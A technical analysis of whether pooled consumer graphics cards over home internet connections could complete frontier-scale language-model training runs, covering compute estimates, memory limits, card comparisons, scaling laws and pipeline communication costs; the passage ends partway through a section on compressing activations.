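# Feasibility of frontier-scale training runs on pooled consumer GPUs

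## What a training run needs and what a gaming card offers

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, software feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The companies behind the strongest models do this in datacenters, where fast dedicated links join thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built to do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A smaller group of developers instead joins machines that belong to many separate owners over the ordinary internet and trains one model across all of them. The startups Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research have each trained models with billions of parameters this way.

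Graphics cards for gaming PCs do the same kind of arithmetic as datacenter GPUs, and millions of people already own one. Could enough of these cards, pooled over home connections, complete a training run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP? One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A consumer GPU is a card sold for gaming PCs, such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, wherever the owner installs it. A node is a participating machine or tightly connected group of GPUs.

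Policy debates often confuse pools of gaming cards with the multi-site training runs that large companies already do. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for a run that one company spreads over several of its own sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for runs on machines that a community contributes. Pooled gaming cards are decentralised in this sense, although some organisation usually still coordinates the work. Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training protocol in 2025.

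### The arithmetic of a training step

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one training step, the model takes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and predicts the next token at every position. This calculation, called the forward pass, runs through the model's layers from first to last. The software then compares the predictions with the real text. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the error. The results form the gradient, which has one number per parameter. A procedure called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust every parameter slightly.

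Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Many cards can share the work of a single step, but in ordinary training step 1,000 can't start until step 999 has finished. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, took about 235,000 steps.

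The total amount of arithmetic follows from counting operations. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs twice as much, because it has to work out derivatives for each layer's inputs as well as for its weights, and that adds 4 more. Hence the standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

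The rule gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. It leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passages. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the parameter count should include only the parameters active for a given token, though the machines still have to store every parameter.

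A fixed compute budget can train a small model on a lot of text or a larger one on less. Experiments that DeepMind published in 2022 led to a common rule of thumb that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best result for a given budget. At that ratio, the formula gives compute as 120 times the square of the parameter count. A budget of 10^25 FLOP is then enough to train a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) of about 289 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. Ten times the budget raises both numbers by the square root of ten, to about 913 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Developers often choose smaller models and more text, since a smaller model takes less compute to run after training. For the same training compute, a smaller model also demands less of memory and the network, which matters a lot for gaming cards.

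No GPU spends all its time on this arithmetic. It also waits for data from memory and for other cards. Software often discards intermediate results to save memory and then recomputes them, which takes time but doesn't advance the training. Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, is the share of a GPU's rated FLOP/s that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. It equals 6 × parameters × tokens processed per second, divided by the combined rated FLOP/s of the cards. Epoch AI assumes an MFU of 30% in its estimate for one of Microsoft's largest AI datacenters. At that share, an RTX 4090 rated at 165 trillion FLOP/s would contribute about 50 trillion.

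### What has to fit in memory

A card that only runs a model needs its weights. A card that trains one needs a good deal more, and the usual recipe comes to about 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight in a 16-bit format, and 2 for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, so that tiny updates do not vanish in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the common Adam optimizer keeps, one of recent gradients and one of their squares

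All of this together is the training state. It takes up about 4.6 terabytes for the 289-billion-parameter model and about 14.6 for the 913-billion one. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, which would hold the training state of 1.5 billion parameters with no room for anything else. But the card must also store the intermediate results of the forward pass (the activations) until the backward pass reuses them. Optimizers that store their averages in fewer bits reduce the 16 bytes per parameter somewhat, but not enough to fit even the smaller model, whose training state is about 200 times the card's memory.

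So the developer has to divide the work. Under data parallelism, several copies of the model train at once on different parts of the data. Kryś and colleagues describe each copy as updating its own parameters and then synchronising with the others. In the textbook version, the copies synchronise at every step, and the messages are as large as the gradient, so they grow with the model. Plain data parallelism speeds up training but saves no memory, because every copy needs room for the whole training state.

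Pipeline parallelism divides the model itself into stages, each a group of consecutive layers held on one machine. Each machine sends its activations to the next stage and, on the backward pass, sends the previous stage the gradients of the activations it received. A machine needs only enough memory for its own stage, so small cards can help train a large model, but the machines must exchange data constantly throughout training. Datacenter operators use both methods together and usually add a third, tensor parallelism, which splits the multiplications inside a single layer across neighbouring GPUs and requires the fastest links.

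### Four cards compared

The table compares NVIDIA's two best-known large gaming cards with two of its datacenter GPUs. The H100 was the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, and the B200 is from the next generation. The speed row is for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, with running sums kept in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't accumulate over thousands of additions.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 (SXM) | B200 |
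| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Dense BF16, trillion FLOP/s | 165 | 209.5 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Link to other cards | PCIe Gen 4, about 64 GB/s | PCIe Gen 5, about 128 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 575 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |

The gaming card figures come from NVIDIA's architecture paper for the RTX 50 series, and the H100 figures come from NVIDIA's H100 datasheet. For the B200, NVIDIA (2026) gives memory and bandwidth for an eight-GPU server, and NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives speed and power. The link speeds count traffic in both directions.

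Advertised speeds are much higher than those in the table. NVIDIA's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), sixteen times the table's figure. That number assumes 4-bit arithmetic and sparsity, a hardware feature that doubles the speed by skipping multiplications when two of every four weights are zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training of a dense model cannot use sparsity. Without it, the figure drops to 1,676 for 4-bit numbers and 209.5 for 16-bit numbers with 32-bit sums. The gap is smaller for the RTX 4090, which has no 4-bit mode. Its highest advertised figure, 1,321, is eight times its dense BF16 speed. The advertised figures therefore make the 5090 look 2.5 times as fast as the 4090, although it is only 1.27 times as fast for BF16 training.

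Datacenter documents have the same problem. The H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for BF16 with an asterisk. An earlier edition (NVIDIA, 2024) explains that the figure is half that without sparsity. The B200 summary gives 36,000 trillion FLOP/s for eight GPUs with sparsity, which is 2,250 trillion per GPU without it. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, an independent specification page, has the same dense figure. Mixing a sparse number for one chip with a dense number for another shifts an estimate by a factor of two.

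Lower precision differs from sparsity because developers do train large models partly in 8-bit formats. An RTX 4090 reaches 330 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic with 32-bit sums, twice its BF16 rate. A pool could in principle use that extra speed, at some risk to training stability. But a datacenter could do the same with H100s, whose rate also doubles, so the ratio between the two cards stays the same.

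That ratio is about six to one, and on paper six RTX 4090s match the arithmetic speed of one H100. They also have 144 GB of memory to its 80, and nearly twice its memory bandwidth. But they draw 2,700 watts against the H100's 700. The B200 looks more efficient still. A server with eight of them can draw 14.3 kilowatts, or almost 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, but even with the whole server's power included, it delivers more than three times as many FLOP per joule as an RTX 4090 on its own. The gaming cards also have slower links. NVIDIA lists no NVLink, its fast direct connection between GPUs, for either gaming card. Two RTX 4090s in one PC exchange data through the computer's general-purpose PCIe slots at about a fourteenth of the H100's speed, which limits how well the six cards' separate memories can work as a single 144 GB pool.

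### From the PCIe slot to the home router

Links between homes are far slower still. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second, or 7.5 megabytes per second. A node in a training run has to both send and receive data, and most home connections upload more slowly than they download, so upload speed is the tighter limit.

An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to its neighbours over NVLink, about 60,000 times as much as a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Sending the full 24 GB of an RTX 4090's memory would take about a twentieth of a second at NVLink speed and 53 minutes over the home connection.

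Published comparisons can make the gap look smaller than it is for home connections. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a 2025 survey by Dong, Jiang and colleagues, describes wide-area networks as 10 to 100 times slower than NVLink inside a cluster. This comparison assumes connections offered by large internet providers, which the survey puts at 10 gigabits per second or more in most cases, and up to 400. A home line at 60 megabits per second has less than a hundredth of that 10-gigabit speed. A fibre subscriber may have ten times the typical upload speed, but no subscription removes delay. The survey gives a delay of up to 200 milliseconds between the United States and Australia, in which time an RTX 4090 could perform tens of trillions of operations.

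If developers ran unmodified datacenter software over home connections, the cards would sit idle nearly all the time. Any serious proposal depends on sending much less data or sending it much less often.

### Why 10^25 and 10^26

Legislators use both numbers as thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. Such thresholds treat compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do, as Kryś and colleagues note, and they are easier to enforce because large datacenters are hard to hide. A run of that size in people's homes would weaken that advantage. The thresholds may also change. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had regarded 10^26 as a starting point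 when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 instead since June, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The two sizes also roughly mark generations of models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models of 2023 and 2024, each took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It estimates that the largest models at the end of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,000 times the compute of the largest pooled pretraining runs. Those runs had reached at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies several times 10^26 for the largest models. This is an outside estimate, since companies rarely publish their training compute.

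Datacenters can now support training runs larger than 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can perform about 3 × 10^20 useful FLOP/s in 8-bit training. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes a little over nine hours and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about four days.

By this measure, 10^26 FLOP looks below the current frontier, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. The total includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the biggest models, Fable and Mythos, used more, and estimates 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0.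 Anthropic has not published a figure for either.

"Frontier-scale" has therefore come to describe either the size of a run or the ability of the model it produces. The largest runs use well over 10^26 FLOP, but a model near the frontier in ability can come from a smaller run, at least at a company with Anthropic's methods. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and the company does not share those algorithms. Training after the model has learned to predict text also matters. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after that first phase, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) links the difference to reinforcement learning, a later phase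 in which the model practises tasks and software rewards success. A volunteer pool that reached 10^26 FLOP with published methods would probably end up with a weaker model than Anthropic gets from the same number of operations.

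## A first estimate of cards and days

The number of cards a pool needs is the compute budget divided by the useful work that one card does during the run:

cards = FLOP / (rated FLOP/s × MFU × seconds × share of time available)

The last term is the fraction of the run that an average card spends training. If every card trains all the time, it equals 1, and cards multiplied by days gives the size of the job in card-days. One card-day is one graphics card working for 24 hours.

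NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at about 165 trillion FLOP/s for dense BF16 training. *Agora* (2026) reports a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 24% for Pluralis-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Pluralis trained over the internet. At that utilization, an RTX 4090 would perform 39.6 trillion useful operations per second, or 3.4 × 10^18 per day. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 2.9 million card-days, or about 29,000 cards running continuously for 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 292,000 cards for the same period.

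An RTX 5090 at the same MFU performs 50.3 trillion useful operations per second, which reduces the time for 10^25 FLOP to 2.3 million card-days, or 23,000 cards for 100 days. This probably overstates the newer card's speed a little, because it would finish each piece of work sooner but exchange data over the same home connection, and so spend more of its time waiting.

The table gives the number of cards for 10^25 FLOP at 24% MFU. For 10^26, multiply by ten.

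| Card | Length of run | Available 100% of the time | Available 50% | Available 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 4090 | 30 days | 97,000 | 195,000 | 390,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 100 days | 29,000 | 58,000 | 117,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 365 days | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 30 days | 77,000 | 153,000 | 307,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 100 days | 23,000 | 46,000 | 92,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 365 days | 6,300 | 12,600 | 25,200 |

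A card that is available 25% of the time runs six hours a day. If each owner lends out one RTX 4090 for eight hours every night, each card is available a third of the time, and a 100-day run would need about 88,000 owners. The number of cards therefore means little without the length of the run and the hours per day.

Epoch AI reached a similar order of magnitude by starting from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate how proteins move. Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if sustained for 100 days. The 29,000 RTX 4090s would deliver 1.2 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s, about half of that peak, and the 10^26 run would need almost five times the peak. But Epoch AI's calculation assumes Folding@home's peak throughput for all 100 days and makes no deduction for the extra communication that training requires.

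### The models these budgets would train

The two example models (289 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, and 913 billion on about 18 trillion) follow the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens each. One of their three methods fits the model's prediction error, or loss, with a formula in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

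loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. With a fixed budget, a larger model must train on less data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why the best ratio of data to model size, D/N, hardly changes with the budget. The two exponents are nearly equal, and if they are exactly equal, the loss is lowest when D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which doesn't depend on the budget. With α at about 0.35 and B at 2.85 times A, this ratio comes to 20.

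Hoffmann and colleagues' projections for large budgets agree well with the example. They pair 280 billion parameters with 5.9 trillion tokens at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and 1 trillion parameters with 21.2 trillion tokens at 1.27 × 10^26. But the largest model they trained to test the rule, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, used about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and 10^26 is more than 170 times that. They also saw the trend bend at high budgets and warned that they might be overestimating the best size for large models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work that also found size and data should grow roughly in proportion, but with fewer tokens per parameter when the data is of higher quality.

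None of this changes the number of cards, because the formula contains only the total FLOP. A developer can spend the same 2.9 million card-days on very different models, as these three ways of using 10^25 FLOP show:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters active per token | Tokens | Training state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 289 billion | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 4.6 TB |
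| Smaller dense model, more data | 70 billion | 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.1 TB |
| Mixture-of-experts, 4% active | 1 trillion | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 16 TB |

The smaller dense model suits a pool best, since it needs only a quarter of the memory. Developers already train much smaller models on far more data per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1,900 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3 8B. At that ratio, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have only 30 billion parameters but would need 56 trillion tokens. FineWeb, the public collection of web text from which Pluralis took its training data, has 15 trillion. The supply of good text therefore limits how small a model a pool can train with the same compute budget.

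The pool has to store all of a mixture-of-experts model's alternative blocks, called experts, although each token passes through only a few. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) puts the compute at about six operations per token for each active parameter, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) likewise counts only the parts of the network that a token uses. An estimate that counts every parameter will be too high. Multiplying all 1 trillion parameters in the table by 42 trillion tokens and by six gives 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times the real figure.

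The 4% active share in the table is realistic. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) puts the share at 4% or less for two recent models, Kimi-K2 and gpt-oss-120b. Whether so small a share is wise depends on whether compute or memory is the tighter limit. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) held the compute per token constant and increased the number of experts from 2 to 256. The loss kept falling down to the smallest active share tested, 0.8%, although the largest budget in those experiments was 3 × 10^20 FLOP. For a fixed total size, *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law* finds a much higher optimum, about 40% for a model of 30 billion parameters and 22% for one of 671 billion. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) finds that performance on reasoning tasks gets worse when the total size is too large for the amount of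 training data. The results for a fixed total size deserve more weight in a pool of 24 GB cards, which has less memory to spare for extra experts than a datacenter does.

### What tuned software gets out of gaming cards

Is 24% too pessimistic? Two teams have trained on consumer cards at much higher utilization, though neither used the internet to connect them.

*LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) presents software for training models on gaming cards inside a single computer. These cards have too little memory for the larger models tested, so the software keeps much of the training state in the computer's main memory and fetches each layer's share shortly before it is needed. It also discards activations and recomputes them. In speed tests on a workstation with four RTX 4090s, it trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 7,800 tokens per second (54% MFU) and a 32-billion-parameter model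 at 3,400 (51% MFU). The models that Schultheis and Alistarh trained from scratch had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 10 billion or 30 billion tokens, which took at most 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

Much of the speed came from careful handling of the links between cards. With NVIDIA's standard communication library, the 14-billion-parameter model ran at 4,300 tokens per second instead of 7,800. LLaMA-Factory, a popular training package, reached 2,600 on the same machine, or about 33% MFU in 16-bit arithmetic. So ordinary software can lose most of a gaming card's speed even before the cards are linked over home connections.

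*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a complete training run using only RTX 5090s. The team, at Tsinghua University, trained a dense 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens at a compute cost of about $6,900. They trained on the first 439 billion tokens with 24 cards for 10.4 days, sustaining 238 trillion FLOP/s per card. For the remaining 960 billion, they used 96 cards for 7.2 days, sustaining 192 trillion FLOP/s per card. The whole run took 938 card-days and about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/600 of 10^25.

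Both teams did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which complicates the comparison with 24%. Luo and colleagues did 72% of the operations in 8-bit format, for which the card is rated at 419 trillion FLOP/s, and the rest in 16-bit format, for which it is rated at 209.5 trillion. Running this mixture at full speed, the card would average 327 trillion. They reached 238 trillion, which is 73% of that peak and 114% of the 16-bit rating. Schultheis and Alistarh also calculate MFU against the peak for their mixture. The table also gives each result as a share of the 16-bit rating, which is the figure used in the cards-and-days formula. The speeds for the four-card PC are calculated from its tokens per second.

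| Setup | Trillion FLOP/s per card | MFU | Share of 16-bit rating | Card-days for 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed pool of RTX 4090s, 16-bit | 40 | 24% | 24% | 2.9 million |
| Four RTX 4090s in one PC, 32-billion model, 16-bit | 106 | 65% | 64% | 1.1 million |
| Same PC and model, mostly 8-bit | 163 | 51% | 99% | 0.71 million |
| 24 RTX 5090s in a cluster, mostly 8-bit | 238 | 73% | 114% | 0.49 million |
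| 96 RTX 5090s in a cluster, mostly 8-bit | 192 | 59% | 92% | 0.60 million |

Switching to 8-bit numbers makes the four-card PC about 50% faster but lowers its MFU, so an estimate based on an MFU without its number format can be off by a factor of almost two.

Luo and colleagues trained models of five sizes in both formats, and the 8-bit versions had only slightly higher loss, equivalent to wasting 2% of the compute. At 1.7 billion parameters, 8-bit training ran 1.36 times as fast, or 1.34 times after accounting for the higher loss. Schultheis and Alistarh are more cautious, noting that low-precision methods often work in short runs but break down in longer ones. The Puro-2B run was long for the model's size, at around 700 tokens per parameter, but it was not a large run.

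### Why home connections lower the ceiling

These results are a ceiling for pooled cards. A home connection adds waiting time and removes none of the losses inside the machine.

The Puro-2B cluster had eight cards in each server and connected the servers with 400-gigabit InfiniBand, a datacenter network more than 6,000 times as fast as the typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The team still had to modify NVIDIA's drivers, because the standard ones do not let gaming cards exchange data directly, so everything passes through the computer's main memory. Removing the restriction raised the one-way speed between two cards from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes per second. A further change let the network adapters reach the cards' memory, which more than doubled the speed at which 24 cards could combine their gradients.

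In the first phase of this job, 24 cards completed a training step every 13 seconds. Each card held about half of the model, so its gradients came to about 2 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Uploading them once over a home connection at 60 megabits per second takes almost four and a half minutes. If the card waited for this upload after every step, it would compute for less than 5% of the time, and its MFU would drop from 73% to between 3% and 4%. Pluralis could reach 24% only by sending far less data and computing during the transfers.

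Even inside the cluster, each card ran 19% slower when the number of cards grew from 24 to 96, because the cards split the same amount of work per step and spent a larger part of each step combining gradients. The pool in the example has 300 times as many cards as that cluster.

Home computers also differ from the test machines. To train a 7-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB card, LLMQ needs 54 GB of the PC's main memory, which Schultheis and Alistarh describe as the limit for a high-end gaming PC. Most gamers own a single card, so they can't use the fast exchange among four cards.

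### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate may be too high for two reasons. First, it assumes 16-bit arithmetic. With the full gain that Luo and colleagues measured from 8-bit numbers, 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.7 million card-days on RTX 5090s instead of 2.3 million. A pool would probably get only part of this gain because, as *Agora* points out, a card that computes faster has less time in which to hide data transfers. Second, larger models may keep cards busier than an 8-billion-parameter one did. According to *Agora*, doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within them. That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a larger model split into more stages also spends more time passing data along the chain. Pluralis, which promotes this kind of training, has also tested it only on models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

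The rated speed could be a little too high or too low. NVIDIA calculates it at the card's boost clock, the higher speed a chip reaches when heat and power allow. In a test of pure matrix multiplication, Schultheis and Alistarh got 103% of the rating from an RTX 4090, but only about three quarters from the L40S, a professional card. A gaming card in a hot room, or one whose owner limits its power, could also fall short.

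The remaining errors all make the estimate too low. A real pool would contain slower cards. By NVIDIA's figures, an RTX 4080 counts as 0.59 of an RTX 4090, and an RTX 3090 as 0.43. In the formula, two cards that each work half the time count as one that works all the time, but a returning card has to download the current weights before it can help. The compute rule omits attention, the comparison of tokens with one another, but this adds very little, making up 1.4% of the operations for LLMQ's 7-billion-parameter model. The estimate also leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that come before a successful run, as do Luo and colleagues' totals.

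A potentially much larger error comes from assuming that a FLOP in a pool contributes as much to training as a FLOP in a datacenter. To save bandwidth, nodes can train separate copies of the model for many steps between synchronizations, but the copies then learn less efficiently. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 nodes, the same result would take six times as much compute, or 175,000 RTX 4090s for 100 days instead of 29,000, though this extrapolates far beyond the data. Each node in the trend also holds a full copy of the model, so a pool that spreads each copy over a few hundred cards would count as far fewer nodes than it has cards.

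Finally, the formula lets cards substitute freely for days, but training steps must run one after another, so a shorter run leaves less time for each. With batches of 63 million tokens, the size Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3, the 10^25 run takes about 92,000 steps. Over 100 days, that leaves 94 seconds per step, in which a home connection can upload about 700 megabytes. By the formula, more than three times as many cards would shorten the run to 30 days, but each step would then have to finish in 28 seconds, enough time to upload about 210 megabytes. The 10^26 run would have 30 seconds per step over 100 days and 9 seconds over 30 days.

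## Splitting a large model across small cards

At 16 bytes per parameter, an RTX 4090 can hold the training state of at most 1.5 billion parameters. One copy of the 289-billion-parameter model therefore needs at least 193 cards, and one copy of the 913-billion-parameter model needs at least 609. The 29,000 cards in the 100-day estimate could hold about 150 copies of the smaller model, and the 292,000 cards for 10^26 FLOP could hold about 480 copies of the larger one.

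A model's layers don't divide among cards as neatly as its parameters. According to *Agora*, each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has about 12 × width² parameters, where width is the number of values that represent each token between layers. A layer with 1.5 billion parameters is about 11,200 wide, so the 289-billion-parameter model would fit on 193 cards only if it had 193 layers of that width. If the developer chose 96 wider layers, each would need 48 GB, which is too much for any one card.

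### Using the PC's main memory

The optimizer's values are the easiest thing to move from the card to the PC's main memory, because training uses them only once per step. Pluralis does this in *Agora*, where each node keeps the 32-bit weights and Adam's two running averages in main memory and updates them on the CPU. This takes 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter off the card. At the remaining 4 bytes per parameter, an RTX 4090 could hold up to 6 billion parameters, but the PC would then need 72 GB of main memory for the rest. Pluralis admitted only machines with at least 80 GB.

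Schultheis and Alistarh went further with LLMQ. On a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, their software could at first train a 0.5-billion-parameter model but ran out of memory at 1.5 billion. They then stored the optimizer's averages in 16 bits instead of 32 and moved even the gradients to main memory, so the card held only two layers at a time, one in use and one in transit. With these changes, it could train a 7-billion-parameter model at 1,400 tokens per second, or 70% MFU. This took 54 GB of main memory, or less than 8 bytes per parameter. The weights and optimizer averages used 42 GB, an 8-bit copy of the weights used 7 GB, and activations used 5 GB.

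LLMQ can train a 14-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 4090. At 14 billion parameters per card, one copy of the 289-billion-parameter model needs 21 cards instead of 193, and one copy of the 913-billion-parameter model needs 66 instead of 609. But at the same number of bytes per parameter, each PC would need about 108 GB of main memory. A PC with 32 GB could hold at most about 4 billion parameters.

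The card exchanges data with main memory through the PCIe slot at about 32 GB per second in each direction, compared with 1,000 GB per second for its own memory. LLMQ hides this delay by running a lot of text through each layer while the next one loads. Transfers to and from a solid-state drive would be about ten times slower than those to main memory, and Schultheis and Alistarh expect that computation could no longer hide the delay.

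Splitting the model into fewer, larger stages also makes each stage slower to transfer. A machine that joins the run has to download its stage, and replicas of the same stage have to exchange weights to stay in agreement. The 16-bit weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter stage take up 3 GB, which a home connection uploading at 60 megabits per second can send in about seven minutes. A 14-billion-parameter stage takes over an hour on the same connection.

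Main memory also doesn't make the card compute faster. LLMQ trains the 14-billion-parameter model on one RTX 4090 at 2,000 tokens per second, so training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take more than four years.

### Giving each node a few experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters belong to experts that work independently, so each card could naturally take a few. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind, called SPES, in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*. Each node trains its own experts and the parts of the model that all tokens use, and keeps the other experts frozen. After a number of steps, the nodes exchange what they have trained.

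A test of SPES trained a model with 2.1 billion parameters and 16 experts on 16 nodes, each with one 48 GB L40S. Each node trained one expert and needed 35 GB of memory, compared with 55 GB under DiLoCo, an established method in which each node trains the whole model. SPES also reduced the data sent by a third.

The memory saving is limited because each node still stores the weights of every expert to process its text. It avoids storing only the gradients and optimizer averages of the frozen experts. By Zhang and colleagues' accounting, that removes three quarters of the memory for each frozen expert, however many nodes take part. The 16-bit weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, so SPES can't fit such a model on a 24 GB card. Even the small test model, at 35 GB, would not fit.

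SPES preserved model quality at small scale. In a comparison of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens, it averaged 51.0% on eight benchmarks, against 50.0% for ordinary training. Because frozen experts learn nothing from the tokens they process, Zhang and colleagues had to blend similar experts early in training. Without blending, the average was 49.0%. Their largest model had 9 billion parameters. The team describes the 16 nodes as linked over the internet, but reports a 17-gigabit Ethernet connection, about 280 times the typical home upload speed.

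A node that stored only some of the experts would have to send tokens to other nodes and get the results back at every layer, whereas a pipeline sends data only between stages.

### What a pipeline sends

For each sequence, activations cross each boundary between stages once going forward, and their gradients cross it once going back. Parameter gradients stay on the card. Each transfer contains one vector per token, so its size depends only on sequence length and model width.

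*Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, by Snewin, gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096, where a sequence of 4,096 tokens produces a message of about 16.8 million values at each boundary, or 67 MB in 32-bit format. Sending it takes about 5 seconds at 100 megabits per second and 9 seconds at 60. By Snewin's figures, an RTX 3090 needs only 0.04 to 0.07 seconds to process the same sequence, which matches the arithmetic for a forward pass through one of the model's 32 layers. With one layer per card, each card would therefore compute for about 1% of the time.

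Wider models need less network traffic relative to computation, because arithmetic grows with the square of the width and traffic only in proportion to it. Doubling the width therefore doubles the computation per transmitted value. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) calls this the square-cube law, after the rule in physics that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area. Adding layers to a stage has a similar effect, because the extra layers add arithmetic but no traffic.

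The same paper shows why developers who train models over the internet use pipelines rather than tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across cards. The law also applies to tensor parallelism, but at 500 megabits per second the method would be practical only for layers more than 65,536 units wide.

In the 289-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 11,200, one sequence produces 92 MB per boundary even in 16-bit format. Uploading that takes 12 seconds at 60 megabits per second, and a card in the middle of the pipeline uploads two such messages per sequence, so it needs 24 seconds. Its share of the arithmetic takes 0.93 seconds at 24% MFU. The balance is better than in Snewin's example because the model is wider, but the pool would still have to shrink its messages about 26-fold to keep the cards at that utilization. If each card uses main memory to hold 14 billion parameters, the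 arithmetic takes 8.7 seconds and threefold compression is enough.

### Compressing the activations

Pluralis shrinks these messages about 100-fold by changing the model's design. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Pluralis researchers, starts from how a transformer handles each token. The token begins as a vector from a lookup table, called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to this vector, so the stages pass along a running total.

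In an ordinary model, a layer can change this total in any direction. In a subspace network, all layers may change it only within the same small set of directions, for example 40 out of 4,096. After any number of layers, the vector x for a token is then

x = e + Uz

Here e is the token's fixed embedding, U is a matrix that lists the 40 directions, and z is a list of 40 numbers. Every node has a copy of U and the embedding table, so the sender transmits only z and the receiver rebuilds all 4,096 values. The gradients sent back need only the same 40 directions, because the earlier layers can't use gradient components in any others.

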